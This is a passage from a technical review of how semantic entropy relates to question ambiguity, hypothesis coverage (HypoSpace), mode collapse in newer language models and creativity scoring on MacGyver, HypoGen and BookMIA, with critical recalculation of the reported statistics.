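*From Answers to Interpretations*, a later paper, improves clarification methods by measuring only the spread of a question's interpretations and ignoring the answers. When the clarifications were kept fixed and only the answering model changed, AUROC on AmbigQA shifted by up to 4.2 points. A question's ambiguity should not depend on which model answers it, so part of what the earlier methods measured as ambiguity was the answering model's lack of knowledge. Ignoring the answers raised the average AUROC over three datasets from 60.9 to 63.3, which is still modest. The analysis still explicitly excludes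 clear questions with several valid answers.

The problem is larger for clear questions with several answers than for unclear questions. For Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues found that the AUROC of first-token entropy fell from 81.0 on single-answer questions to 70.1 on the world-knowledge part of MAQA. The equivalent fall on AmbigQA was only from 78.6 to 76.2. Models tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous question and answer that. Goloburda and colleagues saw the same tendency, and none of their five models asked for clarification on more than 3.5% of the incomplete questions. AmbigQA is therefore an easier test than MAQA for methods meant to fix the problem.

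### Using a separate signal for ambiguity

Staliūnaitė and colleagues take a more practical approach. They accept that semantic entropy mixes two things and train a system to interpret it differently depending on the question. One small neural network learns to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another on unambiguous ones. A third model estimates the probability a that a question is ambiguous, and the system blends the two predictions:

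predicted error = (1 − a) × prediction for unambiguous questions + a × prediction for ambiguous questions

Their data show why there are two predictors. The error rate rose clearly with semantic entropy on questions with little ambiguity, but on highly ambiguous questions it was similar whether semantic entropy was low or high.

With Qwen3 14B, this gating raised the prediction-rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. Trivia questions are meant to have one answer, but an automatic check suggests that many in TriviaQA leave out some detail, which may explain the improvement there. The gains were much smaller when the error predictor could use six uncertainty scores together, with the ratio rising from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA.

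The gains may not come from information about ambiguity. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues replaced the estimated probabilities with the true labels, semantic entropy improved less, to 0.471 and 0.673. They suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. But the estimate may also carry information about errors that the labels lack. The results for iterative prompting on TriviaQA give some support to this explanation, since estimated ambiguity raised its ratio from 0.204 to 0.568, while with the true labels it was 0.196.

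The study also found that semantic entropy could not supply the ambiguity signal by itself. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC for telling ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones was 0.54 on AmbigQA, 0.56 on TriviaQA and 0.50 on a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. The effective number of answers gave the same three values. Hou and colleagues had found nearly the same figure for semantic entropy on AmbigQA with a different model. The model's internal states distinguished the two kinds of question better on AmbigQA, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, so the model represents something about a question's ambiguity that does not show in the spread of its answers.

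### What open-ended tasks do not supply

Ambiguity gating depends on labelled examples. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained on about 10,000 AmbigQA questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or not, and on about 62,000 TriviaQA questions labelled by a model. They also needed reference answers to identify wrong predictions. A collection of research questions has no reference answers, and judging whether a proposed hypothesis is reasonable can take an expert a long time.

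Even with labels, the gate would help little on open-ended tasks. It is useful when some questions are ambiguous and others are not, because it sends the two kinds to different predictors. Nearly every request for a hypothesis or a story has many valid answers, so *a* would stay close to 1 and the system would always rely on the predictor for which semantic entropy is least informative.

A biologist can clarify the question about resistant bacteria from the previous section by naming the species and the drug, which may rule out some mechanisms. Several will usually remain, because the biologist is asking for possible mechanisms, not for a particular one that the question failed to specify.

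Counting facts in Wikipedia also doesn't give a correct distribution for such tasks. People may write about efflux pumps more often than about biofilms, but a researcher choosing what to test has no reason to want hypotheses in proportion to their popularity. A new hypothesis would have a count of zero, and Tomov and colleagues discard questions that have an answer with a count of zero. The most useful missing information is the set of valid answers, which a computer can list in full for some small, artificial scientific problems.

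## Hypotheses whose full list of valid answers is known

A biologist disables gene A in a cell and sees the activity of genes B and C change. Gene A may act on both directly. It may act directly only on B, which acts on C, or only on C, which acts on B. It may also act on both directly while B acts on C, or while C acts on B. Five causal graphs therefore fit the observation. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that several hypotheses fit the same data. If the biologist then disables B and sees C change, only the two graphs in which B acts on C remain.

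In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) built problems of this kind that are small enough for a computer to list every hypothesis that fits. They presented a revised version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. The complete list removes the need for an expert to judge each proposal and lets researchers measure coverage, the share of all valid answers that a set of samples contains.

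### Three kinds of problem

The causal task extends the gene example to graphs with four, five or six nodes. The model reads which nodes changed after each single-node disturbance, then proposes a set of arrows with no loops. A proposal is valid if it reproduces every observed effect. Two proposals count as the same hypothesis if they have the same arrows.

In the voxel task (a voxel is a small cube), the model is given the top view of a 3 × 3 grid and proposes a structure of stacked blocks that matches this view. Blocks cannot float, and no stack can be more than three blocks high. A structure is invalid if it has a block over a square that is empty in the top view, or a block on the third level with none below it on the second. If three squares are occupied, each of the three stacks can have one, two or three blocks, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid structures, such as stacks of 3, 1 and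 2 blocks. With two occupied squares there are 9, and with one there are 3. Chen, Lin and colleagues describe the harder levels as having more views from above, but these counts depend on the number of occupied squares. The instructions in a public copy of the *HypoSpace* code also set the difficulty by the number of blocks in the top view.

The Boolean task imitates genetics. The model is given some combinations of parents with and without a trait, and whether the offspring has it in each case. It then proposes a logical expression that fits these results, such as "the mother has the trait AND the father does NOT". Harder levels allow more kinds of logical operators.

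### Validity, uniqueness and recovery

Chen, Lin and colleagues give each set of proposals three scores. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations. Uniqueness is the share that differ from every earlier proposal, whether or not they are valid. Recovery is the share of the full list that the model has found, so it is the same as coverage.

Suppose a model makes 27 proposals for the problem with three stacks. Three are invalid and differ from one another, and the other 24 are valid but include four repeats. Validity is 24/27, or 89%. Uniqueness is 23/27, or 85%, because the three invalid structures count as new. Recovery is 20/27, or 74%. In most of the experiments the number of proposals equals the number of valid hypotheses, so a model can reach full recovery only if it makes no errors and no repeats.

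### Scores by model and difficulty

The seven models date from May 2024 to August 2025, and newer models have overtaken all of them. The table shows validity and recovery, as percentages, at the hardest of the three original levels.

| Model (version) | Causal, validity | Causal, recovery | Voxel, validity | Voxel, recovery | Boolean, validity | Boolean, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 65.1 | 48.0 |
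| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 52.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 59.3 | 51.1 | 62.3 | 48.7 | 36.9 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 98.2 | 79.5 | 99.0 | 85.2 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 10.4 | 2.3 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 66.6 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 72.8 | 6.7 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 68.1 | 14.1 |

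GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found nearly all the valid hypotheses on the causal and voxel tasks. Some other models missed mainly the more complicated ones. DeepSeek R1, for example, found 96% of the causal graphs with up to three arrows but only 66% of those with more.

These sets were too small to challenge the three best models, so Chen, Lin and colleagues tested those models on a causal problem with 160 valid graphs and a voxel problem with 125 valid structures. Recovery fell to 71.2% for GPT-5, 72.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57.7% for Grok 4 on the causal problem, and to 75.2%, 64.8% and 79.2%, respectively, on the voxel problem. Every proposal was valid, so the entire loss came from repeats. On the causal problem, GPT-5 proposed about 114 different graphs and 46 repeats.

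On the Boolean task, validity also fell as difficulty increased. GPT-5's validity dropped from 100% at the easiest level to 74.9% and then 65.1%, while its recovery dropped from 100% to 72.3% and then 48.0%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had slightly higher validity than GPT-5 at the hardest level, but only because they kept repeating a few valid expressions, which avoided the risk of getting new ones wrong. Their uniqueness was 21.1% and 14.3%, respectively.

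Weaker models failed in the opposite way on the voxel task. Llama 3.3 70B's proposals were widely dispersed when there were 27 valid structures. Two thirds of them were new, but only about a tenth were valid.

The researchers also built a problem from real yeast data. They took six genes that help move material around the cell and recorded whether the yeast survived the loss of each gene and of seven pairs. They listed the logical rules that fit these results. Adding results for more pairs shortened the list, and the largest drop came from a pair where losing both genes kills the cell but losing either one does not. GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every valid hypothesis, and DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 85.7% of them. Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o found none, although 57% to 86% of their proposals were new.

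Chen, Lin and colleagues conclude that limited recovery persists on the yeast data, which does not fit the perfect scores of GPT-5 and Grok 4. Every score is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that the list had only about seven hypotheses, too few to show whether recovery falls on long lists. The ICML abstract of *HypoSpace* describes a consistent failure of leading models, in which validity stays high while uniqueness and recovery fall. Results on the causal and voxel tasks fit this description when the lists are long, but much of the loss on the Boolean task comes from invalid proposals. The full text states that repetition is only one of several causes.

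### When two Boolean hypotheses mean the same thing

The Boolean scores also depend on how finely the hypotheses are clustered. Two parents, each with or without a trait, can be combined in four ways, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 different rules linking parents to offspring. A single observation fixes the result for one combination, which leaves 2³ = 8 possible rules. Yet Chen, Lin and colleagues describe a problem with one observation and 40 valid hypotheses.

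The difference arises because they count expressions, not rules. Their program merges "x AND y" with "y AND x" but keeps "NOT (x OR y)" separate from the equivalent "(NOT x) AND (NOT y)". Each of these two entails the other, so semantic entropy would put them in the same cluster. The highest possible entropy for this problem is ln 8 (2.08 nats) if each cluster is a rule and ln 40 (3.69 nats) if each cluster is an expression.

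At the hardest Boolean level, none of the seven models found any valid expression with four or five operators. But 14 of the 16 rules need no more than two operators if AND, OR and NOT are available, so many of the missing expressions are longer versions of a rule that the model could state briefly. Counting these versions as separate hypotheses makes sense for a geneticist who reads each operator as a separate biological step, but not for one who wants to predict offspring, because no further crosses could tell the versions apart.

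The causal and voxel tasks are better evidence of missed ideas because further observations could distinguish their valid answers. A side view could distinguish two block structures, and disturbing A while holding B fixed would show whether A acts on C directly.

### How many hypotheses repeated sampling can find

Chen, Lin and colleagues explain low recovery with a bound on how many hypotheses repeated sampling can find. Suppose that K hypotheses together hold a share a of a model's probability, and that someone draws N independent samples. The draws that land among the K favourites can yield at most K different hypotheses, however many draws there are. On average, N(1 − a) draws land elsewhere, and each of these adds at most one new hypothesis. Therefore

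expected number of different hypotheses ≤ K + N(1 − a)

Suppose a problem has 100 valid hypotheses and a model never makes an error. Five hypotheses have a probability of 19% each, and the other 95 share the remaining 5% equally. In 100 draws, the model finds at most 5 + 100 × 0.05 = 10 distinct hypotheses on average (the exact expectation is 9.9). Another 100 draws raise this bound only to 15.

The semantic entropy of this model is

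−(5 × 0.19 ln 0.19 + 95 × 0.000526 ln 0.000526) = 1.96 nats,

or 7.1 effective answers. Someone who uses semantic entropy to detect errors, with a threshold tuned on trivia, would flag the model as unsure because its most common answer has a share of only 19%. Someone who measures coverage would find it narrow, since it gives about a tenth of the valid hypotheses in 100 draws. Seven effective answers are many for a question with one right answer and few for a question with 100.

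Dividing the entropy by its maximum, ln 100, would put the score on a scale suited to the problem, but the score still would not measure coverage. A second model that gives seven valid hypotheses equally often and never gives the other 93 has an entropy of ln 7, or 1.95 nats, almost the same as the first model's. After 100 draws, the first model has produced about ten different hypotheses and the second has produced seven. After 10,000 draws, the first has produced more than 99 on average, and the second still only seven. Rare hypotheses add little to the entropy, but they determine how many hypotheses a user can get from many draws.

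### The score of an ideal random sampler

The bound and semantic entropy both apply to independent draws from a fixed distribution. A comparison shows that the *HypoSpace* scores did not come from such draws.

A sampler that draws independently from all 160 causal graphs, with equal probability, has a (1 − 1/160)¹⁶⁰, or 0.367, chance of missing a particular graph in 160 draws. It therefore finds 63.3% of the graphs on average, or about 101, with a standard deviation of about four. No other fixed distribution gives a higher average. GPT-5 found about 114 graphs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found slightly more.

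On the smaller problems, GPT-5 recovered an average of 98.8% of the 27 block structures. The chance that 27 random draws would produce all 27 is 27!/27²⁷, or about 1 in 40 billion. A model can recover this many only if each proposal takes the earlier ones into account.

Chen, Lin and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of their method. In their general account, the model samples independently from a fixed prompt. But their formula for generating a proposal takes the history of earlier proposals as input, and they later call the standard method memory-based decoding. The scores are consistent only with a method that uses earlier proposals.

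GPT-5's recovery of 71.2% is better than the ideal random sampler's, so it cannot by itself show mode collapse, in which a model's outputs are concentrated on some of the valid answers. It does show that GPT-5 repeated itself in more than a quarter of its proposals even though its prompt included the earlier ones. The model may have strongly favored familiar graphs, or it may have had trouble comparing a new graph with as many as 159 old ones, which a short program could do for it. The recovery score does not distinguish between these explanations. The coverage bound does not apply to a model whose prompt changes after every proposal, so the scores cannot confirm it as Chen, Lin and colleagues suggest they do.

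Recovery and semantic entropy are therefore not comparable here. Suppose a model always starts with three stacks of one block and then works through the other 26 structures in order. If 27 people each asked it once, they would all get the same structure, and the semantic entropy would be zero. With a history in the prompt, the same model would give 27 different structures and reach 100% recovery. The entropy of those proposals would be ln 27, or 3.30 nats, but it would describe the list, not the model's distribution of answers to any one prompt.

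Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared the two ways of asking. They use the term accessible diversity for the range of answers from ordinary repeated requests, and latent diversity for the range when each request lists the earlier answers and excludes them. One of their tasks asked for a short story about a well-known member of a profession, such as a chemist. Ten ordinary requests gave between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average, depending on the model. Ten requests with exclusions gave more for every model, and in the most extreme case accessible diversity was a hundredth of latent diversity. In 22% of rounds with exclusions, the model added no new valid name, mostly because it repeated one that the prompt had ruled out.

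*HypoSpace* measures something close to latent diversity. Its scores are relevant to a scientist who keeps asking one model for another explanation, but they probably overstate the variety that many scientists would see if each asked once.

### Repeated requests to newer models

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) is a better source of evidence for mode collapse. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method. The researchers drew repeated answers to the same prompts from newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task, including colouring graphs, writing Python programs and planning under constraints. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it contains. Solutions are different answers in some tasks and different routes to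 the same answer in others.

The seven leading models were right 99.1% of the time on the three easier levels, but their answers amounted to fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem, out of as many as 355. The chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ averaged 0.232 for the leading models and 0.570 for the most diverse of the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which got only 27.3% of its answers right.

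GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, eight on each of 128 problems. It gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem, and 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If a problem had two colourings and this rate of agreement, the semantic entropy would be about 0.12 nats. An error detector would correctly treat the answers as reliable, but the low entropy would not show that other valid colourings exist.

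More attempts barely helped, and even with 512 answers per problem, the model found only one to four solutions to Python problems that have several hundred on average. An ideal random sampler would find about 82% of 300 solutions in 512 draws. These results are stronger evidence of mode collapse than those in *HypoSpace*, because here nothing in the prompt helped the model avoid repeats. They also come from newer and more accurate models, so higher accuracy has not removed the problem.

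### Attempts to widen the search

Chen, Lin and colleagues tried to improve recovery on the hardest Boolean level by changing the temperature. At 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, GPT-4o recovered 8.6%, 14.0% and 10.5% of the hypotheses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 46.0%, 49.9% and 50.3%. Claude Opus 4 recovered its fewest at 0.7. These differences are small compared with the variation between problems. Temperature may also matter less when the growing list of proposals changes the prompt each time.

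Tripling the number of proposals changed recovery by −1.4 percentage points for GPT-4o, +1.8 for Claude Opus 4 and −9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A longer run contains everything found in its first third, so the two falls must come from differences between runs, problems or prompts. The experiment is therefore too noisy to measure the effect of a larger budget precisely, but it does rule out a large gain for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, which still missed at least about three quarters of the hypotheses.

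Another attempt, stratified decoding, had mixed results. The prompt asks for hypotheses of one specific complexity at a time, beginning with the simplest. For the Boolean task, this means asking for expressions with exactly one operator, then two, and so on.

| Model | Usual recovery (%) | Change with stratified decoding (points) | Change on expressions with four or five operators (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
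| GPT-5 | 38.5 | −7.7 | +3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.2 | −9.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 33.3 | +3.9 | +17.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.6 | −19.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17.9 | +7.7 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | +9.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3 | +3.8 | +3.4 |

With stratified decoding, four of the seven models improved overall. Four also found at least one of the longer expressions, which no model had found before. The percentages match a list of 49 shorter and 29 longer expressions, so Grok 4's gain of 17.2 points would be five expressions and a gain of 3.4 would be one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse because the method gave fewer proposals to the short expressions they were good at finding. The method also divides proposals according to how many valid hypotheses exist at each level of complexity, numbers that a scientist with a real problem would not know.

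These experiments don't show whether a model cannot produce the missing hypotheses or just produces others more often. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested this by giving small logic puzzles to four models with publicly available weights. In their main set, the model assigns five entities to five values under a list of exclusions that leaves two, four or six solutions. The prompt states that any valid solution is acceptable. They sent each puzzle in 32 separate requests, so their samples are independent, unlike those in *HypoSpace*.

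On the puzzles with six solutions, the most common solution made up 58% to 72% of valid answers, depending on the model. If all six were equally likely, the most common one in 32 draws would average 26%. When Hou and Tang added facts that left only a rarer solution valid, the three main models found it with average success rates of 95% to 100%. The added facts also make a puzzle easier, so success does not prove that the model had considered the solution before, but it does show that rarity in the samples is poor evidence that a model cannot find a solution.

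The models tended to favour the solution they would reach by first filling in the entity with the fewest remaining options, trying the values in the order listed and stopping at the first complete solution. On new puzzles where this method and a search in name order lead to different solutions, 42% to 48% of the three main models' answers matched this method and 11% to 16% matched name order. Different models also shared a favourite solution far more often than chance would predict, so asking a second model may add less variety than a user expects.

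Hou and Tang got more varied answers by relabelling the puzzle's values and shuffling its facts before each request than by asking for randomness. They translated the answers back, then measured variety by the inverse of the sum of squared shares, which gives common answers more weight than e raised to the entropy does. For the invented model with 100 valid hypotheses, this measure gives 5.5 effective answers instead of 7.1. On the six-solution puzzles, shuffling raised the effective number of answers from about 2.5 to 4.6 for Qwen3 1.7B, while the share of valid answers fell only from 98.4% to 97.0%. Across all the puzzles in the main set, telling the models to choose a solution at random changed the effective share of solutions in use by no more than two percentage points, while raising the temperature by 0.25 increased it by two to nine points.

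## Semantic entropy used as a score for creativity

Most open-ended tasks have no complete list of valid answers, so researchers cannot measure a model's coverage of them. Sen, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, use semantic entropy instead and reverse its usual interpretation. When a task has many valid answers, they treat a high score as a sign that the model has explored more ideas.

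Sen and colleagues borrow the psychologist J. P. Guilford's 1950 distinction between divergent creativity, the ability to produce many different ideas, and convergent creativity, the ability to arrive at one that works. They measure the first with semantic entropy and the second with a panel of language-model judges. The two scores are only weakly correlated, so the researchers infer that semantic entropy on open-ended tasks measures exploration rather than error.

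### Three tasks

For physical problem-solving they used *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a set of 1,683 problems, most of which require an unusual use of everyday objects. In one, the goal is to heat leftover pizza in a hotel room with an iron, a kettle, foil, a hairdryer and a few useless items, without letting the iron touch the pizza. GPT-4 proposed wrapping the pizza in foil and steaming it. The human participants' solution was to wrap it in foil and iron it. In 22% of the problems the goal is impossible, and the correct answer is to say so.

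The research task uses HypoGen, a dataset that O'Neill, Ghosal and colleagues built from 5,478 machine-learning papers (*Sparks of Science*, 2025). A language model extracted from each paper a conventional assumption (the "bit") and the idea that challenged it (the "flip"). In one example, the bit is that a translation system should compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector, and the flip is that it should search the sentence for the relevant parts as it writes each word.

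O'Neill and colleagues give a model only the bit and ask for a new idea. Sen and colleagues give it both the bit and the flip and ask for the reasoning connecting them. They explain that without the flip, every sample from every model would form its own cluster, so all models would have the maximum score. The HypoGen results therefore concern ways of reaching a known hypothesis. This form of semantic entropy could not distinguish between models on the harder and more interesting task of proposing one.

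The stories come from BookMIA, a collection of 512-word passages from 100 books. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to test whether a model had seen a text in training, so it includes 50 books that ChatGPT had memorised and 50 first published in 2023. Sen and colleagues give a model opening and closing sentences and ask for a story that connects them. A model that remembers a book may reproduce the same passage every time, and its low entropy would reflect memory more than a lack of ideas. The published scores average over both kinds of book.

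### Ten candidates at each step

Each model solves 300 problems per task, one step at a time. At each step, it writes ten candidates at temperature 1, and an entailment model groups them by meaning. Sen and colleagues calculate the probability-weighted semantic entropy of the ten and add the most probable candidate to the solution. A problem's score is the average entropy over its steps. With ten candidates, the maximum is 2.30 nats.

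Scoring steps instead of whole solutions can overcount or undercount a model's ideas. Suppose all of a model's solutions involve steaming the pizza, but one begins with boiling water and another with wrapping the pizza in foil. Those first steps go into different clusters although the plan is the same. If another model's solutions include both steaming and ironing, each might begin with the foil, and those steps would share a cluster. Farquhar and colleagues had a similar problem when they resampled sentences from biographies.

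The clustering also adds errors. Sen and colleagues chose the most accurate of six entailment models, but its labels differed from the majority label of three annotators on 12 of 55 pairs of MacGyver steps.

### The quality judge

Three copies of GPT-4o discuss each finished solution, one focusing on the problem, one on the solution and one on the criterion. They store their comments in a database and retrieve only the relevant ones, which uses 63% fewer tokens than an earlier system in which every participant rereads the whole discussion. The copy with the highest confidence then gives a yes-or-no verdict. The criteria are feasibility, safety and effectiveness for MacGyver; feasibility, relevance and scientific accuracy for HypoGen; and coherence, realism and completion of the plot for BookMIA.

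On 50 MacGyver solutions, the panel agreed with the majority of five students on 84.7% of verdicts. The individual students agreed with that majority on 80.0% to 84.7%, so the panel did as well as a person. But even a judge that always answered "feasible, safe, ineffective" would agree with the majority 73.3% of the time, because the majority rated 52% of the solutions feasible, 90% safe and 22% effective.

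The students also often disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.11 and 0.35 for each pair of students. On BookMIA the panel matched the majority of three annotators on 83.0% of verdicts, and the annotators' average kappa was about 0.22. No human checked the HypoGen verdicts, because the papers cover too many specialised fields.

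### Agreement with people about breadth

Sen and colleagues asked three annotators to compare solutions from GPT-4o and from Qwen3 32B with and without written reasoning before its answer. For each of 50 MacGyver problems, the annotators read five full solutions from each of the three setups and chose the broader set of ideas in every pair. Semantic entropy agreed with their majority choices at a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for cosine similarity between answer vectors and 0.34 to 0.37 for three measures based on wording.

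Semantic entropy's lead over cosine similarity is small. The annotators made three comparisons on each of 50 problems, or 150 choices in total. If chance agreement is one half, semantic entropy matched about 117 of these choices and cosine similarity about 112. The kappa of 0.56 is for entropy along one solution path, although the annotators read five solutions. When Sen and colleagues averaged the entropy over five paths, kappa fell to 0.48. They suggest that following several paths brings the models' scores closer together. The experiment supports semantic entropy as a measure of breadth, about as good as cosine similarity and better than counting words.

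They also asked a language model to rank solutions by novelty. Its ranking of 30 MacGyver solutions correlated at 0.80 with the human ranking. Semantic entropy correlated with judged novelty at 0.31 to 0.47 on MacGyver and 0.23 to 0.48 on BookMIA, depending on the model. Entropy over wordings correlated less with judged novelty in seven of these eight cases, so grouping by meaning helps here as it does on trivia.

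However, the prompt tells the novelty judge to look for unexpected uses of tools and ignore feasibility. When Tian and colleagues examined 200 infeasible solutions from GPT-4, the most common error, at 42.4%, was a physically impossible use of a tool, such as stapling duct tape to broken glasses. The judge could count such errors as novel because they are unexpected. A link between entropy and this kind of novelty would therefore appear whether the model was exploring good ideas or making strange mistakes, so evidence of exploration has to come from the relationship between entropy and quality.

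### The case for exploration

Sen and colleagues calculated 36 rank correlations between semantic entropy and quality, for four models, three tasks and three criteria per task. All were between −0.27 and 0.27. On HypoGen and BookMIA, 16 of the 24 were positive, so higher entropy more often went with slightly better work. This is not the pattern expected if semantic entropy mainly reflected missing knowledge, because a model should then do worst on the problems where its candidates vary most.

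Differences between models also suggest that the score does not measure ignorance. On MacGyver, average quality rises from 0.22 for Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, to 0.63 for GPT-4o, but their entropies are similar, at 2.19 and 2.08. A measure of ignorance should fall much further as models learn more. The score cannot be pure noise either, because it agrees with people's judgments of breadth. If it also does not predict failure, exploration is a natural explanation. The equation of Tomov and colleagues makes the weak correlations plausible too, because much of the entropy can come from the task itself when there are many valid answers.

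The MacGyver results fit this account less well. All 12 correlations are zero or negative. For feasibility, the criterion closest to factual error, all four are negative, with magnitudes above about 0.11, the most that chance would usually produce with 300 problems.

These correlations look small partly because a yes-or-no verdict limits their size. They can be converted to AUROC, the scale used for error detection. If ρ is the rank correlation over individual problems and p is the share of solutions that the panel judged feasible, then, ignoring ties in entropy,

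AUROC = 0.5 + |ρ| / √(12p(1 − p))

| Model | Correlation of entropy with feasibility | Share judged feasible | AUROC for detecting infeasible solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.26 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | −0.27 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | −0.22 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy has kept some of its value as an error detector on MacGyver, a task with many valid answers. For GPT-4o, it detects infeasible solutions about as well as entropy over wordings detected wrong answers in the factual tests of Farquhar and colleagues, where the AUROC was 0.691. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 in those tests, which corresponds to a correlation of only −0.50 with correctness if half the answers are right. Sen and colleagues argue that a measure of error should have a strong negative correlation with quality, but the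 correlation is no stronger than this even in the tests that established the method. Two of the four MacGyver correlations are more than half that size.

### How a noisy judge and a narrow range weaken a correlation

The true relationship may be stronger than the measured one, because random errors by the judge weaken the measured correlation. Suppose entropy and real feasibility have a correlation of −0.50, half the solutions are feasible, and the judge gives the wrong verdict at random 15% of the time, which is about the panel's error rate in the MacGyver test. The measured correlation would then be −0.50 × (1 − 2 × 0.15) = −0.35.

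A less accurate judge would weaken the measured correlation more, and research ideas are hard to judge. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's quality scores had a correlation of only 0.307 with average human ratings. If the HypoGen panel were no better, and its errors were unrelated to entropy, a true correlation of −0.50 would appear as about −0.15. But random errors do not reverse a correlation, so they cannot fully explain why most of the HypoGen correlations are slightly positive. A judge with a consistent preference, for example for elaborate arguments, could make them positive.

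A narrow range of scores has a similar effect. Height matters in basketball, but it predicts success poorly among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. If a correlation is r over the full range of scores, and the scores in a sample spread only u times as widely, the correlation in the sample is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = −0.50 and a spread one third as wide, this gives a correlation of −0.19. Accounting for the judge's 15% error rate weakens it to about −0.13, well within the range that Sen and colleagues call weak. The factor of one third is only an illustration, but their scores are close to the maximum, and averaging over steps narrows the spread further.

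### Comparisons between models

The 14 models tested on MacGyver have average entropies between 1.96 and 2.19 nats. With ten equally probable candidates, merging one pair lowers the entropy by 0.14 nats, so the highest average corresponds to about one merged pair per step and the lowest to about two and a half. The most and least "creative" models thus differ by fewer than two merges per step, and the entailment model used to merge candidates is wrong on about one pair in five.

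Vicuna 7B ties for first place with Llama 3.1 70B. Sen and colleagues conclude that divergent creativity does not increase with a model's size or recency, and suggest that training for correct solutions may reduce this creativity. The tie could also occur because both models score close to the ceiling.

Measures without this ceiling do show differences. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on a test of general ability with the variety of their answers to open-ended prompts. The correlation was −0.59 on a benchmark that measures variety by the distances between answers, so models with higher ability scores tended to repeat themselves more. The correlation was −0.32 on another benchmark that also takes quality into account.

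The MacGyver averages may follow the same pattern. Across the 14 models, the rank correlation between semantic entropy and overall judged quality is −0.49. It would be −0.80 without Vicuna 13B, which has the lowest entropy and nearly the lowest quality. There is no good reason to exclude that model, but because one model changes the correlation so much, the result is weak evidence for any conclusion, including that entropy and quality are unrelated.

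Sen and colleagues ran only four models on all three tasks, and two of those are the same model with different settings. In the table, quality is the average share of criteria that the solutions met.

| Model | MacGyver, entropy | MacGyver, quality | HypoGen, entropy | HypoGen, quality | BookMIA, entropy | BookMIA, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.08 | 0.63 | 2.07 | 0.35 | 2.17 | 0.33 |
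| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.13 | 0.27 | 2.04 | 0.29 | 1.89 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 2.02 | 0.52 | 1.72 | 0.47 | 2.19 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 2.08 | 0.44 | 1.66 | 0.51 | 2.19 | 0.38 |

On HypoGen, the two Qwen3 settings have the lowest entropy and the best quality. On BookMIA, the model with the lowest entropy is by far the worst, and the panel found only 3% of its stories coherent. A user choosing a model by entropy would need to prefer low entropy for research reasoning and high entropy for stories.

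The difference may arise because the HypoGen prompt reveals the flip, which makes the task resemble a question with one right answer. A model that can work out how to reach the flip may propose similar steps each time. A story has no given answer to reach, and low entropy may mean that the model keeps producing a stock continuation. With so few models, however, both patterns could be due to chance.

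### What would support the exploration reading

The panel never judges most of the ideas behind the entropy score, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The score comes from ten candidates at each step, but only the most probable one enters the finished solution. A model with one good candidate and nine absurd ones would therefore do well on both entropy and the panel's judgment. Judging all ten would show whether this happens. If the share of good candidates stayed constant as entropy rose, high entropy would mean more distinct good ideas, as Sen and colleagues believe.

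In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) used factual questions with at least three accepted answers and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They removed the wrong responses and counted the semantic clusters among the rest. Raising the temperature of Llama 3 8B from 0.6 to 1.0 increased both the number of distinct correct answers and the share of wrong ones. Both also tended to be higher in larger models. Semantic entropy over all 50 responses would combine the two increases in one number. The gain in correct answers may be partly illusory, since the accepted answers to a trivia question are often different names for the same thing.

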